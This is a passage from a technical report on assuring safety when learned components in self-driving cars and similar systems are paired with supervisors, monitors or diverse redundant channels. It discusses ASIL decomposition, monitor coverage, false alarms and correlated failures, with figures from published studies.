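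In normal traffic, the network's crash rate without the supervisor fell from 0.95 per kilometre at the first stage to 0.29 at the last. The supervisor's coverage fell too, from 76% to 57%. The most striking case came with twice as many vehicles on the road:

| With twice the number of vehicles | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the supervisor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
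| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the supervisor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

By itself, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the supervisor it crashed 18% more often. An engineer who assumed that coverage was the same for both versions would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the supervisor by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

These cars crashed every few kilometres, so the numbers are a poor guide to a mature vehicle, and Terrosi and colleagues offer them only as proof that the effect can occur. Every version was safer with the supervisor than without it, but the experiment guaranteed this, because the supervisor could act only when a crash was imminent and so could not cause one. Even so, an engineer cannot assume that a safer network makes a safer vehicle. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the network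 and the supervisor together after every change, which removes much of the promised saving.

Keeping a separate sum for each type of hazard might recover some of it, because the monitor's coverage of parked cars, for example, should stay roughly constant even if the network overlooks fewer of them. But this needs a list of hazard types that is complete and detailed enough, and nobody has such a list for a network that interprets camera images.

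### Splitting an ASIL between a network and a safety cage

Car manufacturers also use ASIL decomposition, a method in ISO 26262 that allocates levels of development rigour instead of failure rates. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that engineers break a safety requirement into redundant requirements and assign them to sufficiently independent parts of the system, each of which can achieve the safety goal on its own. Each part may then carry a lower ASIL than the original requirement.

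An ASIL D requirement can be split into two requirements at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A. It can also be split into one at ASIL D and one at QM (quality management), for which the developer's normal quality process is enough. The last split suits machine learning. The network that plans the vehicle's path gets QM, and a conventional safety cage around it gets ASIL D.

This makes the work easier for the network's developers but not for the cage's, because the cage has to achieve the safety goal whatever the network does. If the goal is to avoid hitting pedestrians, a cage that overlooks one in 100 doesn't achieve it, however rigorously its developers worked. The basic sum takes into account that the network is dangerous only once in 1,000 hours, but the split does not.

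Decomposition also requires the two parts to be sufficiently independent. Part 9 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) sets out the rules for decomposition, criteria for letting parts with different ASILs coexist, and requirements for analysing dependent failures. Dependent failures include common-cause failures, such as the loss of a power supply that feeds both parts, and cascading failures, such as the network overwriting the cage's memory. A cage that takes its list of obstacles from the network does not meet the independence requirement. If the parts are not sufficiently independent, both inherit the original ASIL, and the developers would have to build the network to ASIL D.

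ASILs mainly govern the care that developers take to avoid systematic faults. Degrees of care can't be multiplied, so splitting an ASIL between two parts is not the same as multiplying the failure probabilities of two modestly reliable parts to get a very reliable pair. Decomposition also leaves ISO 26262's numerical targets for random hardware failures unchanged.

Splitting ASIL D into two parts at ASIL B would lower the integrity level required of the cage, but the network would then need to reach ASIL B. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, points out that ISO/PAS 8800, the newer standard for AI in road vehicles, does not define how a learned system achieves an ASIL. For now, only the split into ASIL D for the cage and QM for the network avoids this problem, because the network then needs no ASIL.

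### A simple channel that may be perfect

Neither method gives the probability that two channels fail on the same occasion. One example claim from Bloomfield and colleagues involves two cameras that each miss 15% of vehicles. If their misses were independent, both cameras would miss about 2% of vehicles (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225). The same vehicles are probably hard for both cameras to detect, so the true figure is likely to be higher. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) cites a statistician's advice not to multiply such probabilities lightly.

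Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is legitimate. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and may well have no design faults.

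Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The pair fails on a demand only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if its design contains a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that a faulty B fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault) = P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

The last step is valid because whether B's design contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand comes next. If both channels contain faults, a difficult demand may make them more likely to fail together, so the product needs an extra term for how far the same demands are difficult for both. Engineers seldom know the size of this term.

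"Perfect" here means only that the channel will never have a safety-critical failure, however long it runs. Evidence for that could include a formal specification, a mathematical proof that the program meets it, and tests with no failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified software.

Some doubts apply to both channels at once, for example that the engineers misunderstood what the plant needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate allowance of 10⁻⁵ for these. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound is

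10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵

This falls in the SIL 4 range for low demand. Because of the allowance, the total cannot fall below 10⁻⁵, however much either channel improves.

The argument needs only a failure probability for A, so A can be a learned channel. A learned channel that fails once in 100 demands reaches only SIL 1 by itself, but pairing it with the same simple channel gives a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3.

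An assessor's uncertainty can make the estimated failure probability much larger than these small numbers. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, an assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two bounds gives 10⁻⁷. But if the assessor can say nothing about the remaining 5%, the safe estimate of the failure probability is about 0.05, because in the worst case both claims are wrong together and the system then always fails. If the assessor is also certain that A fails less than once in 1,000 demands and that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10, the estimate falls to 10⁻⁵ or less. Ruling out high values can therefore reduce the estimate more than lowering the bounds held with 95% confidence.

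In a later paper, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax perfection to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so low that a whole fleet would probably never have a failure.

### Why perception spoils the claim

Littlewood and Rushby also cover a monitor that watches a continuously operating channel, which is closer to a self-driving car:

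rate of undetected failures ≤ M + λ × p

M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor, and p is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If λ is one per 1,000 hours and p is 1 in 1,000, the second term is 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same as 99.9% coverage would give with a flawless recovery function. With 99.9% coverage, though, the monitor in every vehicle misses one dangerous command in 1,000. A possibly perfect monitor will most likely never miss any, but if it has a fault, every vehicle in the fleet has the same fault.

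The claim of perfection covers only the monitor's response to the property its designers chose, and that property may be a poor sign of danger. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 worked exactly as specified when it treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, and the automatic reset blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

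How well a property matches the real event varies from one occasion to the next, and it depends on fallible sensors. For that reason, Littlewood and Rushby measure the match as a reliability and do not extend the claim of perfection to it. A supervisor that uses lidar shows the difference. The program that compares a measured distance with the braking distance is short, and engineers may be able to prove it correct. Whether enough laser light comes back from a dark coat in the rain is a different question on every occasion. Suppose the program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, and the lidar fails to register 1% of the obstacles that the network overlooks. The bound on undetected failures is then

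0.001 × (0.01 + 0.001) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

Even a perfect program would only reduce this to 10⁻⁵, because the lidar's misses dominate.

It is even harder to claim that a supervisor is perfect when it recognises pedestrians with its own neural network. A single failure in testing disproves the claim, and testers find failures in learned models easily, as Bensalem and colleagues noted. Engineers then have two channels that both sometimes fail, and they have to find out how often both fail together.

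### How far to trust the learned channel

Classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider infeasible for machine learning. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, they therefore want designers to minimise their trust in learned parts and guard them with a hierarchy of simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured.

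Bloomfield and Rushby's follow-up, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), recommends treating the learned parts of systems such as self-driving cars as untrusted black boxes. It accepts that a guard may also need AI, since perception is difficult without it, and calls for AI-based checkers that differ from the systems they check and are demonstrably more reliable.

The basic calculation supports the first of those conditions more strongly than the second. A supervisor that makes more mistakes than the network overall still cuts accidents tenfold if it catches 90% of the network's dangerous commands and causes few accidents itself, whereas a very reliable supervisor adds nothing if it overlooks the same pedestrians as the network. High integrity claims demand much more of the supervisor. If designers trusted the network so little that they assumed one dangerous command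 every hour, SIL 2 would require the supervisor to deal successfully with more than 99.9999% of those commands. Few supervisors of a car in traffic could be shown to do that, so in practice designers have to place some trust in the network and produce evidence to justify that trust.

Assessors have no settled way to grade that evidence. Because IEC 61508 still excludes AI from safety functions, a SIL certificate can cover a product's processor, its conventional supervisor and its stop function, but not a network's detection of what is in the road. An inspection such as TÜV Rheinland's review of NVIDIA's virtual fence covers a safety concept and does not certify the finished product to a safety level. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, December 2025) lists the gaps that developers must still close before autonomous AI systems reach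 an integrity comparable to that of conventional ones. A buyer who sees a SIL or an ASIL on a product with a learned channel should therefore ask which part it covers.

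## What share of a learned channel's failures can a monitor catch?

To reach SIL 2, the delivery vehicle in the basic sum needed a monitor that detects about 99.91% of dangerous commands. For a relay, engineers can work out such a figure from failure records and a few bench tests. In published tests on learned channels, monitors have caught from 5% to 100% of failures, depending on the monitor, the failures the testers chose and how many false alarms they accepted.

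### Why engineers can calculate coverage for hardware

A relay has a short list of dangerous failure modes, and experience with thousands of relays gives a rate for each. Suppose the contacts weld shut 60 times in a billion hours, a jammed armature holds them closed 30 times, and damaged insulation lets current bypass them 10 times. If a self-test detects welding and jamming but not the bypass, its coverage is

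(60 + 30) / (60 + 30 + 10) = 90%

Engineers can confirm this by injecting each fault, for example by bridging the contacts with a wire, and checking that the self-test responds. They don't need hundreds of welded relays, because every weld produces the same signal in the self-test.

The method also works for the computer that runs a network. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) suggests altering individual weights to imitate hardware faults, and notes that deep networks are not very vulnerable to soft errors (temporary faults such as a flipped bit in memory). The resulting coverage figure applies only to hardware faults.

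The network's own mistakes still have no agreed list of failure modes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes building one by collecting failures, grouping similar ones and describing each group. Such a list would contain only failures that testers have already found, and each entry would cover many situations. For example, "pedestrian partly hidden by a van" includes pedestrians hidden to any degree in any light, and a monitor may catch some of these cases and miss others. Coverage is therefore the monitor's average detection rate across all the channel's dangerous failures in use, weighted by how often each case occurs, and engineers rarely know those frequencies.

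*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a formally specified monitor can supply the diagnostic coverage ISO 26262 requires, even when an AI component fails without warning. Engineers may well be able to prove that a monitor detects every violation of its specification, but they cannot tell from the proof what share of dangerous failures violate the specification. For example, a network that never detects a pedestrian does not violate a rule that detected pedestrians must not vanish between frames.

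### What each kind of monitor can detect

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the main sources of error with the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but appears in too few training images. The way the developers set up the training may also cause the network to fail to learn a sign that does appear in the training images. An input check might catch the Chinese sign and the rare one, but it would pass the sign that the network failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training data.

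| What the monitor checks | Failures it can detect | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions, such as position and weather, using other sensors | Use outside the operational design domain | Mistakes inside the domain |
| Whether the input resembles the training data | Mistakes caused by unfamiliar objects, blur, fog or a faulty camera | Mistakes on ordinary-looking inputs |
| Whether the network's internal activity resembles its activity when it is right | Some mistakes on ordinary-looking inputs | Mistakes that produce normal internal activity |
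| The network's confidence, or disagreement between several versions of it | Mistakes with low confidence | Confident mistakes, and mistakes that all the versions share |
| Whether the output is plausible | Impossible sizes, shapes or positions | Plausible wrong answers |
| Whether successive outputs are consistent | Objects that flicker, jump or change type | Steady mistakes, such as an object the network never detects |

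Checks on a network's internal activity come closest to catching ordinary-looking mistakes. A simple check records the range of each internal value when the network is right, and raises an alarm when a value falls outside its range. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, which discards the network's estimate if the internal features it relies on are absent, even if the image looks valid and the output has high confidence. This check would still pass an estimate if the features were present but the network combined them wrongly.

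Monitors that detect different failures can complement each other. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that detects erratic behaviour by checking whether a robot's planned actions stay consistent over time. A robot can act consistently and still do the wrong thing, so a second monitor uses a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, to assess from video whether the task is progressing. Together they detected every failure in a box-closing task, but the false-alarm rate rose to 13%.

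### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Researchers often score an input monitor by how well it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for scoring it instead by how many of the network's errors it catches. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), which examines how to set alarm thresholds, uses the same standard.

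Guérin and colleagues tested two image classifiers on 27 combinations of ordinary and unusual images. They knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector. When the unusual images showed objects of unknown types, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or altered to fool the classifier.

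Even 7% is probably too high an estimate of the share of failures the detector would catch. Suppose a classifier gets 6% of ordinary images wrong and every image of an unknown object wrong. In a test with 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 images of unknown objects, it makes 600 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so a perfect detector of unknown objects catches 94% of all errors. If the test has only 100 images of unknown objects and still 10,000 ordinary ones, the same detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%.

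An input monitor also rejects correct answers. In one of Guérin and colleagues' examples, brightening the images reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted approach. The second compared four simple properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with the training data. The third checked the network's internal values.

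| Monitor | Network's errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 20% | 19% |
| Internal activity | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The input monitor did little better than rejecting images at random, since a random 19% of the images would also contain about 19% of the errors. The check on internal activity was more selective. With all three monitors in use, 17.7% of the answers that got through were wrong, compared with 20.2% without them.

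The monitors were deliberately simple, and the standard was strict, requiring the network's box to overlap the true runway with an IoU of at least 0.7. More sophisticated monitors should do better, but Dario and colleagues conclude that these ones reject too many answers to be used in a safety-critical system.

### A supervisor that increased the number of missed pedestrians

SMIRK is a simulator-based emergency-braking system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians on country roads. Radar finds objects ahead, and a neural network decides whether the camera shows a pedestrian there. A supervisor checks whether the detected object resembles the training data, and if it doesn't, the car does not brake. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains that this is meant to prevent sudden braking for something like a traffic cone.

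The supervisor uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image (here to 1,024 numbers) and then rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the supervisor rejects an input that differs greatly from its rebuilt version. The developers first gave it the whole camera image, but the background outweighed the object in the comparison, so they switched to only the area around each detection. When the detection network misses a pedestrian, there is no detection to check, so the supervisor catches none of these failures.

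The developers tested the system on one set of simulated images, and separate engineers tested it on another.

| | Network alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections per image within 80 m, developers' test | 0.42% | 0.012% |
| False detections per image within 80 m, independent test | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, developers' test | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, independent test | 0.18% | 3.2% |

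The supervisor removed most of the false detections, but in the independent test it also made the system miss about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. Across all distances it wrongly rejected 2,762 pedestrians, 92% of them male figures. In the developers' own test, there were only 21 wrong rejections. Both sets of images came from the same simulator, so a monitor's false-alarm rate can change greatly even between similar datasets.

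SMIRK still met its requirement to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Accepting more misses in exchange for less unnecessary braking may also be reasonable in a car with a driver, who can brake for a missed pedestrian but can do little when the system brakes suddenly. In a car without a driver, nobody could compensate for the extra misses.

### Vision-language models as monitors

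A vision-language model might recognise dangers that its developers never listed, such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator. The researchers drew the car's planned path on the camera image and asked a model whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. One model flagged 4.6% of the frames with unsafe paths, and another flagged 39.1%.

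The researchers then trained a simple classifier to turn each model's internal activity into a danger score. They used conformal prediction, a statistical calibration method, to set the alarm threshold so that about 90% of known unsafe examples would score above it, giving more weight to examples that resembled the current scene. The method guarantees that the monitor will also catch at least 90% of new unsafe cases on average, provided they come from the same mix of situations as the examples.

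| | Unsafe frames flagged | Safe frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, uncalibrated | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The calibrated models clearly did better than chance, since flagging half the frames at random would catch only half the unsafe ones. But Qwen raised three false alarms for every correct one, even though one frame in six was unsafe, far more than on a real road. The test also did not meet the condition for the guarantee, because neighbouring video frames resemble each other and the scenarios were new.

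Other tests raise doubts about whether such models use the image at all. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that six openly available models relied strongly on language patterns and made confident driving decisions even without an image. *Lost in Fog* (2026) monitored a driving model by treating a change in its explanation as a warning that sensor noise had disturbed the driving. Under severe noise, this monitor caught only 63.3% of the failures, because the model kept producing fluent explanations while its planned path went wrong, and it raised false alarms in 27.1% of the other cases. The method also compares each noisy image with a clean copy, which a car on the road does not have.

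### How many failures a coverage claim needs

By the rule of three, testers need about 300 representative dangerous failures, all caught by the monitor, to show a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. They need about 3,000 to show a miss rate below 0.1%. If the monitor misses one failure, they need about 470 instead of 300 to show a miss rate below 1%.

A channel that fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours takes about three million hours to produce 3,000 failures. Showing directly, without a coverage figure, that accidents happen less than once in a million hours would take just as long, so waiting for natural failures saves no time. The wait also grows as the channel improves. Developers can save time only by using simulation or injection to produce failures faster than they occur in use.

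The failures must also be independent. Marques and colleagues' test included 2,489 unsafe frames, but their whole data set came from 90 simulated drives. Even if every drive had contained an independent danger and the monitor had caught all 90, its miss rate could have been as high as 3.3%.

ISO/IEC recommends basing the size of a test on the target failure rate and the required confidence, and stresses that the test data must resemble the data in use. It also suggests adding extra examples of rare events with serious consequences. These examples reveal problems sooner but change the measured coverage, the share of failures the monitor catches. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of failures in fog and 60% of failures involving hidden pedestrians. A test with equal numbers of each kind of failure would show 79% coverage. If nine out of ten failures on the road involve hidden pedestrians, coverage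 there is 64%.

### Why injected failures may not represent real ones

Bridging a relay's contacts with a wire has the same effect on the circuit as a real weld. When testers add noise or blur to images, however, they choose the type and strength, and the resulting mistakes may not resemble those the network will make in use. This choice greatly affected the results of Dario and colleagues, who corrupted their landing images in five ways at three strengths each. The share of errors that the input monitor caught ranged from 16% for one level of frosted-glass blur to 100% for several other combinations. For heavier defocus blur, it reached 100% by rejecting every image, including those the network got right. On the ordinary images, the same monitor caught 20% of the errors.

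Testers can also unintentionally choose failures that the monitor is good at catching. An input monitor that measures brightness will do well on artificially brightened images, but it may miss a failure that occurs when a pedestrian is behind a van door, because the image's brightness may not change. A standard set of image corruptions is also unlikely to include some real causes of failure. Hodge and colleagues' examples include a camera mounting that vibrates more as it ages and a program that expects Celsius but receives Fahrenheit.

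SMIRK's supervisor rejected every sphere, cone and pyramid in the tests, but real roadsides contain animals, signs and rubbish. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports a detector for autonomous ships that caught every hazard and raised false alarms on only about 4% of normal images. The test was small, and the hazards were edited into photographs, which may have left traces that made them easier to detect than real hazards.

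### How false alarms lead designers to weaken monitors

Dangerous failures are rare and monitors check often, so most alarms are false even when the false-alarm rate is tiny. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36 million checks in 1,000 hours, the time a typical channel from the earlier example takes to fail dangerously once. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, that is 36 false alarms for each dangerous failure. The ship detector checks every one or two seconds, so its 4% false-alarm rate would mean more than one false alarm a minute if the checks were independent.

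Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, requiring several alarms in a row, or switching the monitor off where it performs badly. Each of these lowers coverage or delays the response. SMIRK's developers switched their supervisor off for objects within 10 metres because it could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at that distance. A coverage figure therefore applies only to the settings used in testing, and a later adjustment to reduce false alarms invalidates it.

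Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a simulated robot arm could afford if every alarm stopped the task and restarted it. In simplified form, the highest worthwhile false-alarm rate is

p/(1 − p) × (saving from stopping a failing run early) / (cost of interrupting a good run)

where p is the share of runs that fail. If 14% of runs fail, and stopping a failing run saves a fifth of what interrupting a good one costs, the limit is about 3.3%. For the robots in the study, even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at once could afford only 2.0% to 3.3%. These costs are in time rather than injuries, and preventing an injury would justify many more interruptions. But an operator notices the lost time every day and may never see the injury that the monitor prevents, which creates pressure to loosen it.

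A monitor must also catch a failure early enough for the system to act. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed runs from many earlier moments, either letting the robot continue or first making it back away and release its grip. In one set of 66 failures, only 34 had a moment when either response had at least a 50% estimated chance of success. In the other 32, a correct alarm would have done little to help finish the task, although stopping could still have prevented damage. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats detection as evidence of diagnosis, not protection, when no response is available in time.

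### Can other evidence support a coverage figure?

Engineers can count only the failures that lead to hazards, since many of a network's errors are harmless. SMIRK's tests, for example, counted a box that covered only part of a distant child as a false detection, although braking for the child would have been right. Counting collisions or dangerous commands gives a figure that fits the basic sum. But it leaves fewer failures to test with, and engineers have to simulate what the whole vehicle would do after each error. Whether an error is harmless can also depend on speed, traffic and the road surface, so the figure may not apply in different conditions.

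Engineers can also use a conservative bound on the monitor's coverage. If a monitor catches 285 of 300 representative failures, its measured coverage is 95%, but at 95% confidence they should claim only about 92%. They can also give the monitor no credit for kinds of failure they haven't tested. If 70% of dangerous failures are of well-tested kinds, and the monitor catches 99% of those, they would claim 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%. That coverage would cut accidents by about a factor of three.

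The 70% is hard to justify, but a statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate can help. If 30 of 300 independently collected failures are each the only example of their kind, there is roughly a 10% chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide failures into kinds, and it stops applying if the network or its surroundings change.

Data from use have the right mix of situations, but an alarm log doesn't record the failures the monitor missed. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that the correct answers are often unavailable in operation, so developers track changes in the data instead. These changes can suggest that a network is getting worse, but they don't show which answers were wrong.

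Developers can find some of the missed failures by checking earlier frames. If the network first detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, earlier frames may show the same person at 40 metres. This doesn't work for someone the network never detects, so developers also need a separate sensor or human reviewers who check footage where the monitor raised no alarm. If the channel has one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours and the monitor has 99% coverage, the monitor misses one failure in 100,000 hours, and reviewers would have to check about that much footage to find it. Field data are therefore much better at disproving a high coverage claim than at establishing one. A handful of missed failures in the first few thousand hours would be enough to reject the 99% figure.

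## How much do diverse learned channels add?

Instead of relying on a monitor, engineers can use several learned channels for the same job, which is option (c) of TR 5469. Studies of conventional programs since the 1980s, and of networks more recently, have found that channels fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. With independent failures, two networks that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million.

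### Ways to make channels differ

Copies of one network share all its mistakes, so the channels have to differ. The table illustrates the main kinds of diversity that ISO/IEC lists, using pedestrian detection as the example.

| What differs | Example | What the channels may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Two companies each train a detector | Public training images and a common specification |
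| Labelling rules | One team labels a person on a scooter as a pedestrian, the other as a vehicle | The images |
| Problem formulation | One network draws boxes around people, the other marks the road surface that is free | The camera |
| Training data | Images from different cities | Rare situations missing from both sets |
| Hardware | Two makes of processor | Every mistake the networks make |
| Sensing | A camera and a radar | Weather, calibration and timing |
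| AI technology | A neural network and a set of decision trees | Data and labels |

Software engineers call this method N-version programming. ISO/IEC describes the machine-learning version as training several models independently so that they are unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases. In an earlier large test, conventional software did not meet this expectation.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

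*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities separately wrote the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random test cases.

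The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases if failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight versions failed.

The students found the same parts of the problem difficult. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Versions from both universities shared faults, and so did the version by the most experienced real-time programmer.

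Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that majority voting among three of these versions was still, on average, ten times as reliable as a single version. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular system. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work in which Hatton similarly concluded that using several versions can improve reliability even when they do not fail independently.

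### Why failure probabilities do not multiply

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separately written programs would fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, which is a measure of how difficult that input is. On any one input, two separately developed versions both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

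P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result of multiplication. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 1% of inputs defeat a model half the time, and that the rest defeat it once in 1,000. One channel then fails on

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.6% of inputs

If two such channels failed independently, both would fail on 0.0036% of inputs. The model gives

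0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.25%

This is about 70 times more. When the first channel fails, there is an 83% chance that the input is one of the difficult ones, so the second channel also fails about 42% of the time.

A third channel with majority voting does not solve the problem. On an input of difficulty θ, at least two of three channels fail with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. In the example, the majority is wrong on 0.50% of inputs, compared with 0.6% for one channel. If the channels failed independently, the figure would be 0.011%.

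Hardware engineers describe the same effect with the beta factor, β, the share of one channel's failures that also affect the other. If each channel fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is about β × p. IEC 61508 provides a checklist for estimating β, which usually gives 1% to 10% for sensors. It covers factors such as physical separation and maintenance, so engineers cannot use it to estimate β for two trained networks. In the example above, β is 42%.

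### Choosing designs with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions that developers build by deliberately different methods, so that an input can be difficult for one and easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative:

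P(both fail) = (mean of θ<sub>A</sub>) × (mean of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

Suppose that channels A and B each have their own difficult 1% of inputs, with no overlap. Both channels then fail together on 0.0011% of inputs, which is less often than if their failures were independent. But if a tenth of A's difficult inputs are also difficult for B, the figure rises to 0.026%, or 24 times as high. The benefit therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the overlap, which engineers seldom know. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

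Diversity can also make the individual channels worse. If developers divide their labelled images between two networks to keep the training data separate, each network learns from only half of them. A pair with little overlap can then fail together more often than a pair of better networks with more overlap. In aircraft software, Boeing decided against diverse versions for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps protect against mistakes in the requirements. Airbus used diverse software in the A320 family but did not rely on it for certification.

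### How often do learned channels fail together?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks to classify small images, and varied the training data, the architecture and the random starting weights. Even between the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60. For two channels that each fail with probability p and whose failures have correlation ρ,

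P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each network is wrong on 1% of images, a correlation of 0.60 means that both are wrong on about 0.6%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent, so the second network removes only about 40% of the failures. Gottschalk and colleagues were able to train networks with an average correlation of zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Their images were much simpler than road scenes, so the 0.60 figure can't be assumed to hold for a car.

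In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested two arrangements on street scenes from a driving simulator. In one, they ran the same network on images from up to five cameras, spaced 0.3 metres apart across the front of the car. In the other, they ran up to five different networks on the image from the centre camera. They counted the errors that all channels shared, including missed objects and false detections.

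| Number of channels | Errors shared by all: same network, more cameras | Errors shared by all: same camera, more networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Using different networks helped more than adding cameras of the same type, but less than full independence would have. Five independent channels, each as accurate as the first, would have shared errors on only 0.03% of objects. The choice of networks also mattered, since two YOLO networks with similar architectures shared errors on about 15% of objects, compared with 7% for the best pair of dissimilar networks.

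Deliberate attacks can also affect several networks at once. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data. A sticker designed to hide a stop sign from one channel may therefore hide it from a second channel that uses the same camera.

Buying models from different makers does not guarantee diversity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. These tests did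 not involve safety functions, but they give designers reason to be cautious about checking one vision-language model with another, because the models' remaining mistakes may become more alike as both improve.

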